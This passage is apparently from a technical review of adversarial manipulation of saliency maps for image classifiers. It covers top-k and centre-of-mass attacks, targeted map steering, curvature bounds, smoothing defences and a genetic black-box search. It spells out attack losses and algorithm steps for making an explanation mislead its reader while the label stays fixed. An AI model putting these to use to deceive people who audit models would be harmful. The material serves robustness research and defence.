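The substitution is not always necessary. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, normally use a smooth function called GELU instead of the ReLU. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* avoids zero second derivatives in ReLU networks by explaining the logarithm of the predicted probability instead of the raw class score. This works because the step that turns scores into probabilities is smooth. The second derivatives still don't account for the ReLU's kinks, however, and they nearly vanish when the network is almost certain of its answer.

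### What the attacks did to 512 photographs

The main experiment used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly. The largest perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 8, or about 3 per cent of the usual range of 0 to 255.

The baseline was random noise that raised or lowered each pixel by the full budget. At a budget of 8, fewer than 30 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three attribution methods. Two unrelated maps of these images, which have roughly 50,000 pixels, would share about 2 per cent of their top 1,000, so the noise did not completely erase the original ranking.

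The directed attacks did far more damage, and even a budget of 2 changed the maps significantly. The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks had similar effects on top-k overlap and rank correlation, but the centre-of-mass attack moved the saliency further across the image. Ghorbani and colleagues found that this displacement was the measure that best matched their own impression of how different two maps looked.

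Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack on every measure. One likely reason is that points on the line from the baseline to the image move less than the image does. When the image changes by $\delta$, the midpoint changes by only $\delta/2$, and points near the baseline hardly change. This doesn't guarantee stability, as the $\max(x_1,x_2)$ example showed, and a better search might have narrowed the gap between integrated gradients and the other methods. The search already took a lot of computation, since 300 steps with 100 gradients in each average meant 30,000 gradients per image, all of which the program had to differentiate again.

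### A truck explained by a cloud

In the published examples of the centre-of-mass attack, the original and altered photographs look the same to a person, but the saliency moves from the animal pictured to areas that a viewer would not consider important.

In a targeted attack, Ghorbani and colleagues used a segmentation algorithm to outline a cloud above a trailer truck in a photograph, and made the cloud the target region. With a budget of 8, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the saliency map highlighted the cloud. The attack worked on both integrated gradients and the plain gradient. The researchers report no average result for targeted attacks, because each photograph needs its own target region. The example is therefore evidence that such a change can be made, but not of how often it is possible.

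Ghorbani and colleagues write that the attacks did not significantly change the network's confidence. Confidence stayed at 99.9 per cent for their monarch butterfly, but it rose from 55.4 to 99.8 per cent for one llama and from 71.1 to 94.8 per cent for another. Although both llamas kept the same label, some change in the explanation would be reasonable given such large changes in confidence. Kiourti and colleagues propose a stricter rule that limits how far the class score may move, and the llamas would probably not count as valid pairs under it.

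### How much of the damage a viewer would see

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, reran the attacks on SqueezeNet and argued that the low overlap under random noise makes it look like a strong attack because top-k overlap is sensitive to shifts of a pixel or two. Ghorbani and colleagues had themselves noted that noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

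Kamath and colleagues count a top pixel as retained if it lies within a few pixels of a top pixel in the other map. For one photograph of a flower, the exact overlap after an attack was 14 per cent. A two-pixel tolerance raised it to 40 or 62 per cent, depending on which map the tolerance was applied to. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a one-pixel tolerance raised the overlap for integrated gradients from around 40 per cent to above 90.

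Slack also makes agreement by chance much more likely. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the experiment used the top 100. If two unrelated maps each had 100 top pixels scattered at random, they would overlap by about 13 per cent without slack and about two thirds with one pixel of slack. For the top 1,000 pixels in an ImageNet photograph, three pixels of slack would raise chance agreement from 2 per cent to about 60 per cent. Real saliency maps are more clustered, which lowers the figure, but a high score on the tolerant measure still needs to be compared with chance.

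The criticism applies most strongly to the random-noise result, where most of the lost overlap could be small-scale reshuffling of saliency. It applies less to the truck image, where saliency moved to a different object.

### Newer networks

Later networks are still vulnerable, though results differ on which kind is more vulnerable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* reports a white-box search on a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer, both trained from scratch on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The score is the distance between the original and perturbed attributions, each scaled to length 1, minus a penalty for changing the prediction. The distance ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. With ordinary training, the ResNet-50 scored 0.61 on average and the transformer 0.11. Ignoring the penalty,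 these scores correspond to angles of about 35 and 6 degrees.

Pesce and colleagues found the reverse with a black-box attack on pretrained networks. They took a photograph from the class that the network ranked second, selected the pixels with the highest attribution scores, and blended them faintly into the original photograph. This one-step attack changed the explanations of a vision transformer more than those of a ResNet-18. But they measured the total change in the scores instead of the change in direction, and their networks had been trained on all of ImageNet. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the architecture, the training or the measure.

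### The argument from dimension

To explain why such small changes work, Ghorbani and colleagues looked at the Hessian $H$, the table of all second derivatives of the class score $S$. For a small change $\delta$ to the input,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta .$$

The Hessian therefore limits how much the plain-gradient map can change when the input changes slightly, and later theorems about curvature start from this bound. A linear model has $H=0$, so its map does not change.

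The simplest model that is not immune has a single unit, $S=g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a curved function such as the logistic. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $g''(w^\top x)\,ww^\top$. Dividing the change in each feature's score by the score itself gives

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i}=\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\;w^\top\delta .$$

An attacker makes $w^\top\delta$ as large as possible within the budget by changing every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The result is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and all its entries are the same size, that sum is $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

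For a logistic unit with an output of 0.9, the ratio $g''/g'$ is −0.8. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives these relative changes:

| Input | Number of values | $\sqrt d$ | Relative change in each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loan application | 4 | 2 | 1.6% |
| A Boston housing record | 13 | 3.6 | 2.9% |
| A CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 55 | 44% |
| An ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 388 | 310% |

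The last figure is too large for a first-order approximation to be accurate, but the trend is clear.

An attack on the one-unit model changes every score by the same proportion. The ranking therefore stays the same, and so do the scores once they are divided by their total, as Ghorbani and colleagues do with their maps. For the map to change shape, the model needs at least two units with different weight vectors, so that an attack can strengthen one pattern relative to the other. The effect of dimension applies to each unit, but the one-unit formula cannot by itself explain the truck example.

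Second, the growth with $d$ comes from the $\ell_\infty$ budget, which allows a larger Euclidean distance when there are more inputs. If the budget limited the Euclidean distance instead, the largest possible $w^\top\delta$ would be $\varepsilon$ for any number of inputs.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images, which measure 32 by 32 pixels, were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs, and they take this as support. The support is fairly weak because the two experiments used different networks and different values of $k$.

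The argument implies that attributions should move much less for tables than for images if the model is smooth and each feature has the same small budget. With 13 columns, the factor $\sqrt d$ is about a hundred times smaller than for an ImageNet photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it does not cover tree ensembles, whose jumps do not depend on $H$, or searches that allow larger changes to each feature.

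### Changing the explanation without the prediction

In the one-unit model, the direction that changes the gradient most also changes the prediction most, so an attacker cannot change one without the other. In larger networks these directions differ, which lets an attacker change the gradient while leaving the prediction alone.

Ghorbani and colleagues analyze a network with one hidden layer whose units have perpendicular weight vectors. The gradient of the score is a weighted sum of all those vectors, but the input change of a given length that alters the gradient most lies along only the vector of the unit with the strongest curvature. If 100 units contribute equally to the score, the angle between the gradient and this change is about 84 degrees.

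They then measured the angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, on a network they had retrained with softplus. The two directions were generally close to perpendicular. A small step along the direction that changes the explanation most therefore usually has little effect on the prediction, which helps explain how the attacks could leave the label unchanged without a term to preserve it.

Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always within 4 degrees of perpendicular, so near-perpendicular directions are less remarkable than they may seem. The axis of Ghorbani and colleagues' histogram runs from 30 to 150 degrees, which suggests that for some images the two directions are much more closely related than random directions would be.

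If the weakness in a network's predictions is largely separate from the weakness in its explanations, protecting the predictions should do little for the explanations. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* They used adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small input changes designed to alter its prediction. As they increased the amount of adversarial training, accuracy under attack rose from 0 to 35 per cent.

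Chen and colleagues then attacked the explanations, trying to make one image's saliency map match another's. The attack removed 40 per cent of the difference between the maps in the ordinary network and 38 per cent in the most heavily trained one. The difference was almost twice as large in the heavily trained network both before and after the attack, so the larger remaining difference is little evidence of greater stability. In a second experiment, they changed the training so that explanations became easier to attack, and the network's resistance to misclassification stayed the same.

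## Steering a saliency map to a chosen target, and the role of curvature

Ghorbani and colleagues moved a truck's saliency onto a cloud, but they targeted only one region of the map and held only the label fixed. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues tried to control the whole map while keeping every class probability almost constant. In their opening example, they turn a photograph's saliency map into a line of text saying that the explanation has been manipulated.

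A close match to the target map gives a lower bound on the worst-case instability. If the original map and the target are 1.0 apart and the search gets within 0.2 of the target, the map has moved by at least 0.8. The worst case may be larger, because some other reachable map may be farther from the original. Targeted manipulation is also more worrying than untargeted manipulation, since anyone who wants to mislead a reader usually needs a particular explanation.

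### The loss function

Let $f(x)$ be the list of all class outputs, $\phi(x)$ the saliency map and $\phi^t$ the target map. The search looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\mathcal L(x')=\|\phi(x')-\phi^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2 .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the new map and the target. The second penalises any change in the network's outputs, including the outputs for classes to which it assigns low probability. The constant $\gamma$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Without the second term, the search could obtain a cat's saliency map by changing the input until the network classifies it as a cat.

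The algorithm starts at the original image and minimizes this loss by gradient descent, clipping the pixels to valid values after each step. Like the earlier attacks, it replaces each ReLU with softplus during the search and then tests the final image on the original network. Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results by raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during a run, so the smoothed network gradually approached the original one.

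The formula has no perturbation budget. The researchers also wanted a small perturbation, but they only checked its size afterwards. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with the earlier curves of top-k overlap at a budget of 8.

### A dog with a cat's explanation

The main experiment used VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each of six explanation methods, Dombrowski and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of photographs. One photograph in each pair supplied the target map, and the algorithm altered the other to make its map match the target.

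Three of the methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. The other three change the rules for passing information back through the network. Guided backpropagation discards negative components along the way, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn, and pattern attribution multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data.

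One pair in the paper is a dog and a cat. The altered photograph still looks like the original dog, but its saliency map closely resembles the cat's for all six methods. A person who trusted the map would conclude that the network had recognised the dog from a shape that is not in the picture.

None of the manipulated images changed class. The median Euclidean change in the outputs was on the order of 0.001 for every method, so in a typical image no class probability moved by more than a few tenths of a percentage point. These manipulations therefore avoid an objection to the earlier attacks, some of which changed the network's confidence considerably.

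Dombrowski and colleagues measured how closely the manipulated maps matched their targets using correlation, mean squared error and structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The match was close on all three. They also published the images from every run, so readers can check results beyond the dog example. The attack on the plain gradient gave comparable results on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

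The experiments show that the search could reach a wide variety of realistic maps. Sarpong and Commey overstate this when they summarise this line of work as showing that the change in the attribution can be made arbitrarily large. The experiments rescaled every map so that its scores added up to 1, which caps the distance between any two maps, and the targets were mostly maps of other photographs. The search also needed the network's weights and usually 1,500 steps per image, and Pesce and colleagues describe such requirements as stringent.

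### How a bend in a surface turns the gradient

Dombrowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why such a small change is enough. They consider all the inputs for which the output for the winning class is the same as for the original image. With two input features, these inputs form a curve, like a contour line on a map of hills. With 150,528 pixel values, they form a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space.

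The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, which is perpendicular to the contour of constant output. An attacker who must keep the output constant can only move along this contour, so the gradient's direction changes only as much as the contour bends.

Moving a distance $s$ along a circle of radius $r$ turns the perpendicular by exactly $s/r$ radians, so the rate of turning is the curvature, $1/r$. A step of 1 turns it by about half a degree when the radius is 100, while a step of 0.016 turns it by about 90 degrees when the radius is 0.01.

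The contours of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, the contour through $(1.00,\,0.99)$ runs straight up to $(1,1)$, then turns left at a right angle and passes through $(0.99,\,1.00)$. Its curvature is infinite at the corner and zero elsewhere. Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds the corner, and the maximum curvature becomes $\beta/\sqrt2$. The table shows how far the gradient, scaled to length 1, moves between the two points.

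| Version of the model | Sharpest curvature | Curvature × path length | Actual change in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 7.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 71 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| ReLU | infinite | no limit | 1.41 |

### The curvature theorem

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises the table's third column to deep networks. Take a network with softplus units, let $\phi$ be the gradient of its winning output scaled to length 1, and let $S$ be the surface of constant output through a point $p$. The theorem has two conditions, both concerning the part of $S$ within some distance $\varepsilon$ of $p$. This part has to be connected, and the unscaled gradient must be at least some fixed length $m>0$ everywhere on it. Then, for every point $p_0$ on that part,

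$$\|\phi(p)-\phi(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\;d_S(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\;d_S(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature anywhere on that part of the surface, and $d_S$ is the length of the shortest path along it between the two points. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights and on $m$.

The proof first bounds the second derivatives by $\beta$ times a sum of products of the layers' weight sizes. It then divides by the length of the gradient to bound the curvature, so the gradient must not vanish. (Near the top of a round hill, where the slope is almost zero, the contours are tiny circles that bend sharply.) Finally, it adds up the turning along the path from $p$ to $p_0$.

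The path has to follow the surface because the gradient turns as the surface bends. Two almost identical images can be far apart along a folded surface and have completely different gradients. A perturbation budget limits only the straight-line distance between images, so the theorem alone does not limit the worst-case instability within a budget.

It also assumes that the output stays exactly constant, which the attack achieves only approximately. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, by the same group, drops this assumption. If the size of the Hessian is at most $H^*$ everywhere, the unscaled gradient can change by at most $H^*$ times the length of any path between the two inputs. Since the path no longer has to keep the output constant, it can be a straight line, so the gradient changes by at most $H^*\varepsilon$ within a budget $\varepsilon$.

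Both bounds are too loose to be useful numerically. If each of VGG-16's 16 layers had a weight size of 10, the products in $C$ would exceed $10^{16}$, while two gradients of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart. The theorem is more useful for identifying changes that might improve stability, namely smaller weights and a smaller $\beta$. It guarantees a stable gradient when curvature is low but doesn't show that high curvature makes the gradient unstable, so evidence that curvature is responsible has to come from experiments that reduce it.

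### Smoothing the explanation

The simplest such experiment is β-smoothing. The original network still makes the prediction, but a copy with softplus in place of each ReLU produces the explanation. The attack used large values of $\beta$ to stay close to the original network, whereas the defence uses a value of about 1 to reduce the curvature.

When Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to their manipulated images, lowering $\beta$ made the maps look less like the target and more like the explanation of the unaltered photograph. This happened for all six methods, although the theorem covers only the gradient.

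An older technique, SmoothGrad, has a similar effect. It averages the gradients computed at many copies of the image, each with random noise added. For a single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging over a certain bell-shaped noise distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit. This is because a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, and averaging over the noise turns the jump into a gradual rise. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1.00,\,0.99)$, SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 tends to $(0.528,\,0.472)$, and softplus with $\beta=10$ gives $(0.525,\,0.475)$.

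The proof does not extend to deeper networks, where the evidence is that β-smoothing and SmoothGrad produce maps that look alike. β-smoothing takes less computation because it needs one forward and backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

### An attacker who knows about the smoothing

Undoing an attack on the unsmoothed map is a fairly easy test of smoothing, because the attacker never tried to fool the smoothed map. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore ran 100 targeted attacks directly on the smoothed explanations. The resulting maps resembled their targets less than in the attacks on unsmoothed maps, even though the changes to the photographs were about as visible or more visible. Smoothing therefore made the manipulation harder but did not prevent it.

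The comparison may overstate how well β-smoothing works as a defence. The attack ran for 1,500 steps on the unsmoothed maps for five of the six methods, but for only 200 or 500 steps on five of the six smoothed maps. The researchers may have chosen shorter runs to keep the altered photographs comparable, though a longer search could have come closer to the targets.

Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *On Smoothed Explanations*, found a more serious weakness. Smoothed explanations resisted mainly additive attacks, which add a small number to each pixel value. An attacker could manipulate the smoothed maps again by combining these attacks with non-additive changes, such as slightly shifting the image's contents.

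### What a smoothed map explains

A smoothed map describes the smoothed network, which may behave differently from the one that made the prediction. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call this discrepancy an explanation gap. They argue that the graininess of a plain gradient map is partly real information, because ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and smoothing hides that reliance.

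In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with softplus at $\beta=1$. Its attributions became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy on the ten classes of Imagenette fell from 77 to 10 per cent, which is chance. At an input of 0, this softplus returns 0.69 and a ReLU returns 0, and such errors can build up over 50 layers. A β-smoothed explanation of this network at $\beta=1$ would describe a model that cannot classify these images. Other architectures may tolerate the swap better.

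Light smoothing can make saliency maps both more stable and more accurate, though. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) tested SmoothGrad with increasing amounts of noise on handwritten digits. As the noise increased, sensitivity to small input changes kept falling. Infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts the effect of perturbing the input, fell at first and then rose.

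### Training for lower curvature

Training the network to have low curvature avoids the gap, because the same smoother network then produces both the predictions and the explanations. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* combines three measures on CIFAR-10: softplus units from the start, weight decay (which keeps the weights small) and a penalty on the size of the Hessian. After random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range was added, the correlation between the original and new gradient maps was 0.32 for an ordinary network and 0.73 for the network trained with all three measures. For integrated gradients, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.82. The experiment used only random noise, so it provides little evidence about the worst case.

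Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, instead penalise only the largest curvature during training. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes maps sharper but can make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output, and that smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training restores stability. Other methods aim to keep feature rankings stable rather than to lower curvature.

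Penalties on curvature are expensive, because they require extra derivatives at every training step. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour found that ordinary training can achieve much the same effect if the learning rate is high enough. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move at each step, and their argument has two parts:

1. A high learning rate rules out sharp minima. Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12 a\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is a weight and $a$ is the curvature. Each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta a$, so training settles there only if $a<2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.005$ the curvature can be as high as 400, but with $\eta=0.5$ it must be below 4.
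2. Flatness in the weights carries over to the inputs. A network's first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so the output's sensitivity to one is tied to its sensitivity to the other. Earlier theorems turn this link into an upper bound on the input gradient, and an approximation then gives a bound on the input Hessian.

Their Proposition 1 combines the two parts. A higher learning rate should lower the expected input curvature, provided that training is close to convergence, the loss is smooth and a certain ratio of signal to sensitivity in the layers does not fall as the rate rises. The proof is less conclusive than it looks because it mostly compares upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee smaller curvature. The smoothness condition also fails at a ReLU's kinks.

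The measurements are more persuasive. The table gives results on Imagenette, using the score from the previous section, where lower means more stable.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 score | Transformer accuracy | Transformer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, high learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
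| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smoother activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |

For ResNet-50, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the typical angle between the maps from about 35 degrees to 6 and also improved accuracy. Training with the explicit penalty did equally well but took about four times as long. Training the vision transformer at a single high rate was unstable, so the researchers used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for its final classifier. They stopped every model at the same training loss, so the gain is less likely to come from differences in how well the models fit the data.

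The search behind these scores took only 10 steps per image, against 300 for Ghorbani and colleagues, so the true worst cases are probably larger. With the high learning rate, ResNet-50's score had a standard deviation of 0.24 around its mean of 0.10, so some images still had very unstable maps. Scores also did not always improve. For integrated gradients on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.14. Nobody has yet shown the effect on networks trained on all of ImageNet.

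### Why the gain often stops at attention

Transformers offer another kind of explanation. Each attention layer computes how much weight every image patch gives to every other patch, and people often draw these weights as a saliency map. The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

A high learning rate tends to concentrate attention on fewer patches, which leaves room for a larger change in the attention map. Suppose four patches have weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. If an attack swaps the first two weights, the map changes by a Euclidean distance of 1.36. With weights of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, the same swap changes it by only 0.06. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour express this in terms of entropy, which is highest when all the weights are equal. In their Proposition 2, which does not involve curvature, the lower the entropy a layer can reach, the larger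 the possible change in its attention map.

On Imagenette, the high learning rate left the score for the last layer's attention map at 0.14 but raised the score for attention rollout, which combines the maps of all layers, from 0.12 to 0.35. Attention rollout thus became much less stable, although the same training made the gradient maps more stable.

To test whether softmax was responsible, the researchers trained transformers whose attention weights do not have to add up to 1. In these models, the high learning rate reduced the rollout score from 0.29 to 0.17 and the last-layer score from 0.47 to 0.33. This supports their diagnosis, but removing the constraint is a weak remedy, since both scores are still worse than those of the softmax transformer trained at a low rate. Softmax also does not always block the gain, because in a smaller softmax transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the high learning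 rate cut the last-layer score from 0.91 to almost zero, although the rollout score rose from 0.70 to 0.77.

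## Genetic search when gradients are unavailable

Most of the image attacks so far follow the gradient of the saliency map, so they need the network's weights and a differentiable attribution method. LIME provides no such gradient, and an outside auditor rarely has the weights. Bayesian optimisation needs only queries, but it is suited to searches of a few hundred queries, which is very few for an image with thousands of pixel values.

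*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm instead. It keeps a large population of altered images and repeatedly combines the ones that changed the explanation most. It also estimates how often a random change of the same size would alter the explanation about as much. Often this would almost never happen, even for images where the search succeeds easily.

### Two kinds of failure

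Let $y$ be the class that the network assigns to the original image $x$. For an altered image $x'$, define

$$J(x')=\max_{i\neq y} f_i(x')-f_y(x').$$

$J$ is negative as long as the label stays the same. To compare saliency maps, Huang and colleagues mainly use the Pearson correlation between their scores, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. They define two failures:

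- The label stays the same but the explanation changes ($J<0$ and a correlation below 0.4).
- The label changes but the explanation stays the same ($J\ge 0$ and a correlation above 0.6).

The cut-offs come from a rule of thumb for correlations, and values between them count as undecided. Worst-case instability covers only cases where the explanation changes but the label does not. An unchanged explanation for a wrong label is closer to the opposite fault, since the map stays the same when it should change. This fault matters to anyone who inspects saliency maps to catch mistakes, because the map for the misclassified image would look normal.

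The search defines the difference $D$ between two maps as one divided by their correlation, so it favors unrelated maps. A map with every score reversed would have a correlation of −1 and might mislead a reader more, but it would not score highly on this measure.

### The algorithm

To look for a changed explanation with the same label, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Make 1,000 altered copies of the image by adding random noise within the perturbation budget.
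2. Run the network and the attribution method on each copy. The copy's fitness is $D$ if it keeps the original label and $-D$ if it does not.
3. Draw pairs of parents at random, with probabilities proportional to fitness.
4. Swap a random half of the pixels between the two parents to produce two children.
5. Mutate the children by changing some of their pixels at random, without leaving the budget.
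6. Combine parents and children into the next generation and go back to step 2. Stop after 500 rounds, or earlier if the best fitness no longer improves.

Suppose four copies keep the label and have fitness 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 5. The algorithm draws them as parents with probabilities of 10, 15, 25 and 50 per cent. Weak copies still get a chance, which keeps the population varied and makes the search less likely to settle too early. A fifth copy with a difference of 12 and a changed label has fitness −12, below all the others. (A probability can't be negative, so a working program has to shift such scores or set them to zero.)

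The penalty depends only on the label, so the network's confidence can change substantially without penalty, as in the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues.

Finding a copy with a wrong label but the same explanation takes an extra stage, because random noise changes the label of almost none of the initial copies. The algorithm first uses $J$ as the fitness, which pushes the population towards misclassification. Once more than half the copies are misclassified, it switches to a score equal to the correlation for misclassified copies and the negative of the correlation for the rest.

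On a face photograph from the CelebA collection, progress in the search for a changed explanation levelled off after about 300 rounds. Populations larger than 500 made little difference.

A full search computes 500,000 explanations per image. With gradient × input on MNIST digits, 1,000 explanations took about 0.02 seconds on a fast graphics processor, so a search would take about 10 seconds. With LIME, 1,000 explanations took 99 seconds on MNIST and 740 on CelebA, so a search would take nearly 14 hours for one digit and more than four days for one face. The method works on any explanation in principle, but for LIME and SHAP on images it is practical only with fewer explanations per search or a lot of hardware.

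### Comparison with random sampling

Huang and colleagues gave random sampling the same 500,000 tries per image as the genetic search and compared the largest changes each method found. For this test, the genetic search maximised the mean squared difference between the maps. The results are averages over 100 test images per data set.

| Data set | Search | Mean squared change | Euclidean change | Change-to-distance ratio |
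|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Genetic | 1.549 | 36.1 | 13.7 |
| MNIST | Random | 0.271 | 15.2 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Genetic | 42.436 | 328.1 | 314.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.589 | 38.5 | 40.2 |
| CelebA | Genetic | 3.204 | 192.2 | 65.6 |
| CelebA | Random | 0.013 | 11.3 | 3.6 |

The mean squared change exaggerates the gap between the genetic search and sampling because it squares every difference. On CelebA, the genetic search found a mean squared change nearly 250 times larger than half a million draws did. The Euclidean change was only 17 times larger, though that is still a large gap.

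The Euclidean gap is about 2.4-fold on MNIST, 8.5-fold on CIFAR-10 and 17-fold on CelebA. It grows with the number of pixel values, which is consistent with the earlier argument from dimension, but the networks and budgets also differ across the datasets.

The gap between random sampling and genetic search varies too much to correct a sampled instability score by multiplying it by a constant. Sampling can also get the order wrong. Under random sampling, the MNIST explanations look less stable than the CelebA ones, with a Euclidean change of 15 against 11, but the genetic search finds changes of 36 for MNIST and 192 for CelebA. Raw sizes are hard to compare between networks, but the same reversal could happen between two candidate models for one task and lead someone to choose the less stable one.

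Huang and colleagues write that earlier estimates of the local Lipschitz ratio, including those of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, came from random sampling. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, so these gaps don't carry over directly to the Boston housing results. The genetic search's figure is not the true maximum either. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with a white-box search, which might have found larger changes for the methods that have usable gradients.

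### How rare are the failures?

The worst case describes what a determined searcher can find. For accidental changes, such as camera noise, the share of all images within the budget that fail is more useful. Huang and colleagues estimate this share by treating every altered image within the budget as equally likely. Real measurement errors are not spread so evenly, so the estimate is only a rough guide to how often accidental changes cause failures.

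The obvious method is to draw random images and count the failures. If one image in 100,000 fails, this takes about 100,000 draws to find a single case and many more for a precise estimate. Subset simulation, a technique from reliability engineering, breaks the problem into easier steps:

1. Draw some random images within the budget and rank them by how much the explanation changed.
2. Find the level of change that the top tenth exceed.
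3. Starting from those images, make many small random moves, rejecting any move that leaves the budget or drops below the level. With enough moves, this gives a fresh sample of images that all exceed it.
4. Find the level that the top tenth of the new sample exceed. About one image in 100 in the whole budget exceeds this second level.
5. Repeat until the level reaches the definition of failure, and multiply the shares together.

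Multiplying five steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each gives 1 in 100,000, although no single step had to find anything rarer than 1 in 10. For one MNIST image, 100 million ordinary random draws were enough to check the answer, and the two estimates agreed closely.

The reported reduction in samples depends partly on what is counted. For same-label failures on MNIST, the paper reports needing 15,000 samples, compared with 11 million random draws for equal precision. But that count leaves out the small random moves in step 3. With 250 moves per sample, as in the main experiments, the total is about 3 million explanations, which is less than a fourfold reduction. The reduction is much larger for rarer failures. Counted the same way, the CelebA estimate would need about 8 million explanations, compared with 900 trillion random draws.

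The estimates vary widely. The paper gives two estimates of the probability that the explanation changes while the label stays the same, one averaged over 10 images per data set and the other over 100. It reports them as natural logarithms, which the table converts to probabilities (for example, −12.25 becomes $e^{-12.25}$, or about 5 in a million).

| Data set | Average over 10 images | Average over 100 images |
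|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 in a million | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 8 in a billion |
| CelebA | 2 in 100 trillion | 4 in 10 billion |

Failures on CIFAR-10 are by far the most common in one column and fairly rare in the other. Ten images are clearly too few. The averages are probably of logarithms, which a few extreme images can dominate. If one image fails 10 per cent of the time and another once in $10^{27}$, the average of the logarithms corresponds to 1 in 100 trillion, while the plain average is 5 per cent. Anyone who wants to know how often explanations go wrong needs the plain average or, better, the full distribution.

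Even so, the larger sample distinguishes rare failures from absent ones. On CelebA, random changes almost never brought the correlation below 0.4, but the genetic search reduced it to 0.08 on average. The low correlations found by the search matter if deliberate attacks are a concern, though an engineer worried about sensor noise could reasonably ignore them.

### Attribution methods and training

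On 100 MNIST images, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were the most robust to input changes that alter the explanation but keep the label, while guided backpropagation and gradient × input were the least robust. Integrated gradients also had an advantage in the earlier white-box results.

When LIME used 200 random variations per explanation, the search drove the correlation almost to zero on all three data sets. On MNIST the search was hardly needed, since about 69 per cent of random changes were enough. The main cause seems to be that LIME divides an image into about 40 patches before scoring it, and slight noise can move the boundaries between them. When Huang and colleagues kept the patches fixed, the worst correlation rose to 0.36 on MNIST and 0.35 on CelebA, and random failures became extremely rare. On CIFAR-10 the worst correlation stayed near zero. Much of the instability therefore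 came from LIME's patches rather than from the network. Bin edges can similarly make LIME's scores jump on tabular data.

The training method also affected stability. The table gives the average of the lowest correlations the search found without changing the label, so higher values mean more stable explanations.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Penalty on curvature | Adversarial training | Test accuracy, ordinary → adversarial |
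|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 99% → 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 88% → 70% |
| CelebA | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 92% → 79% |

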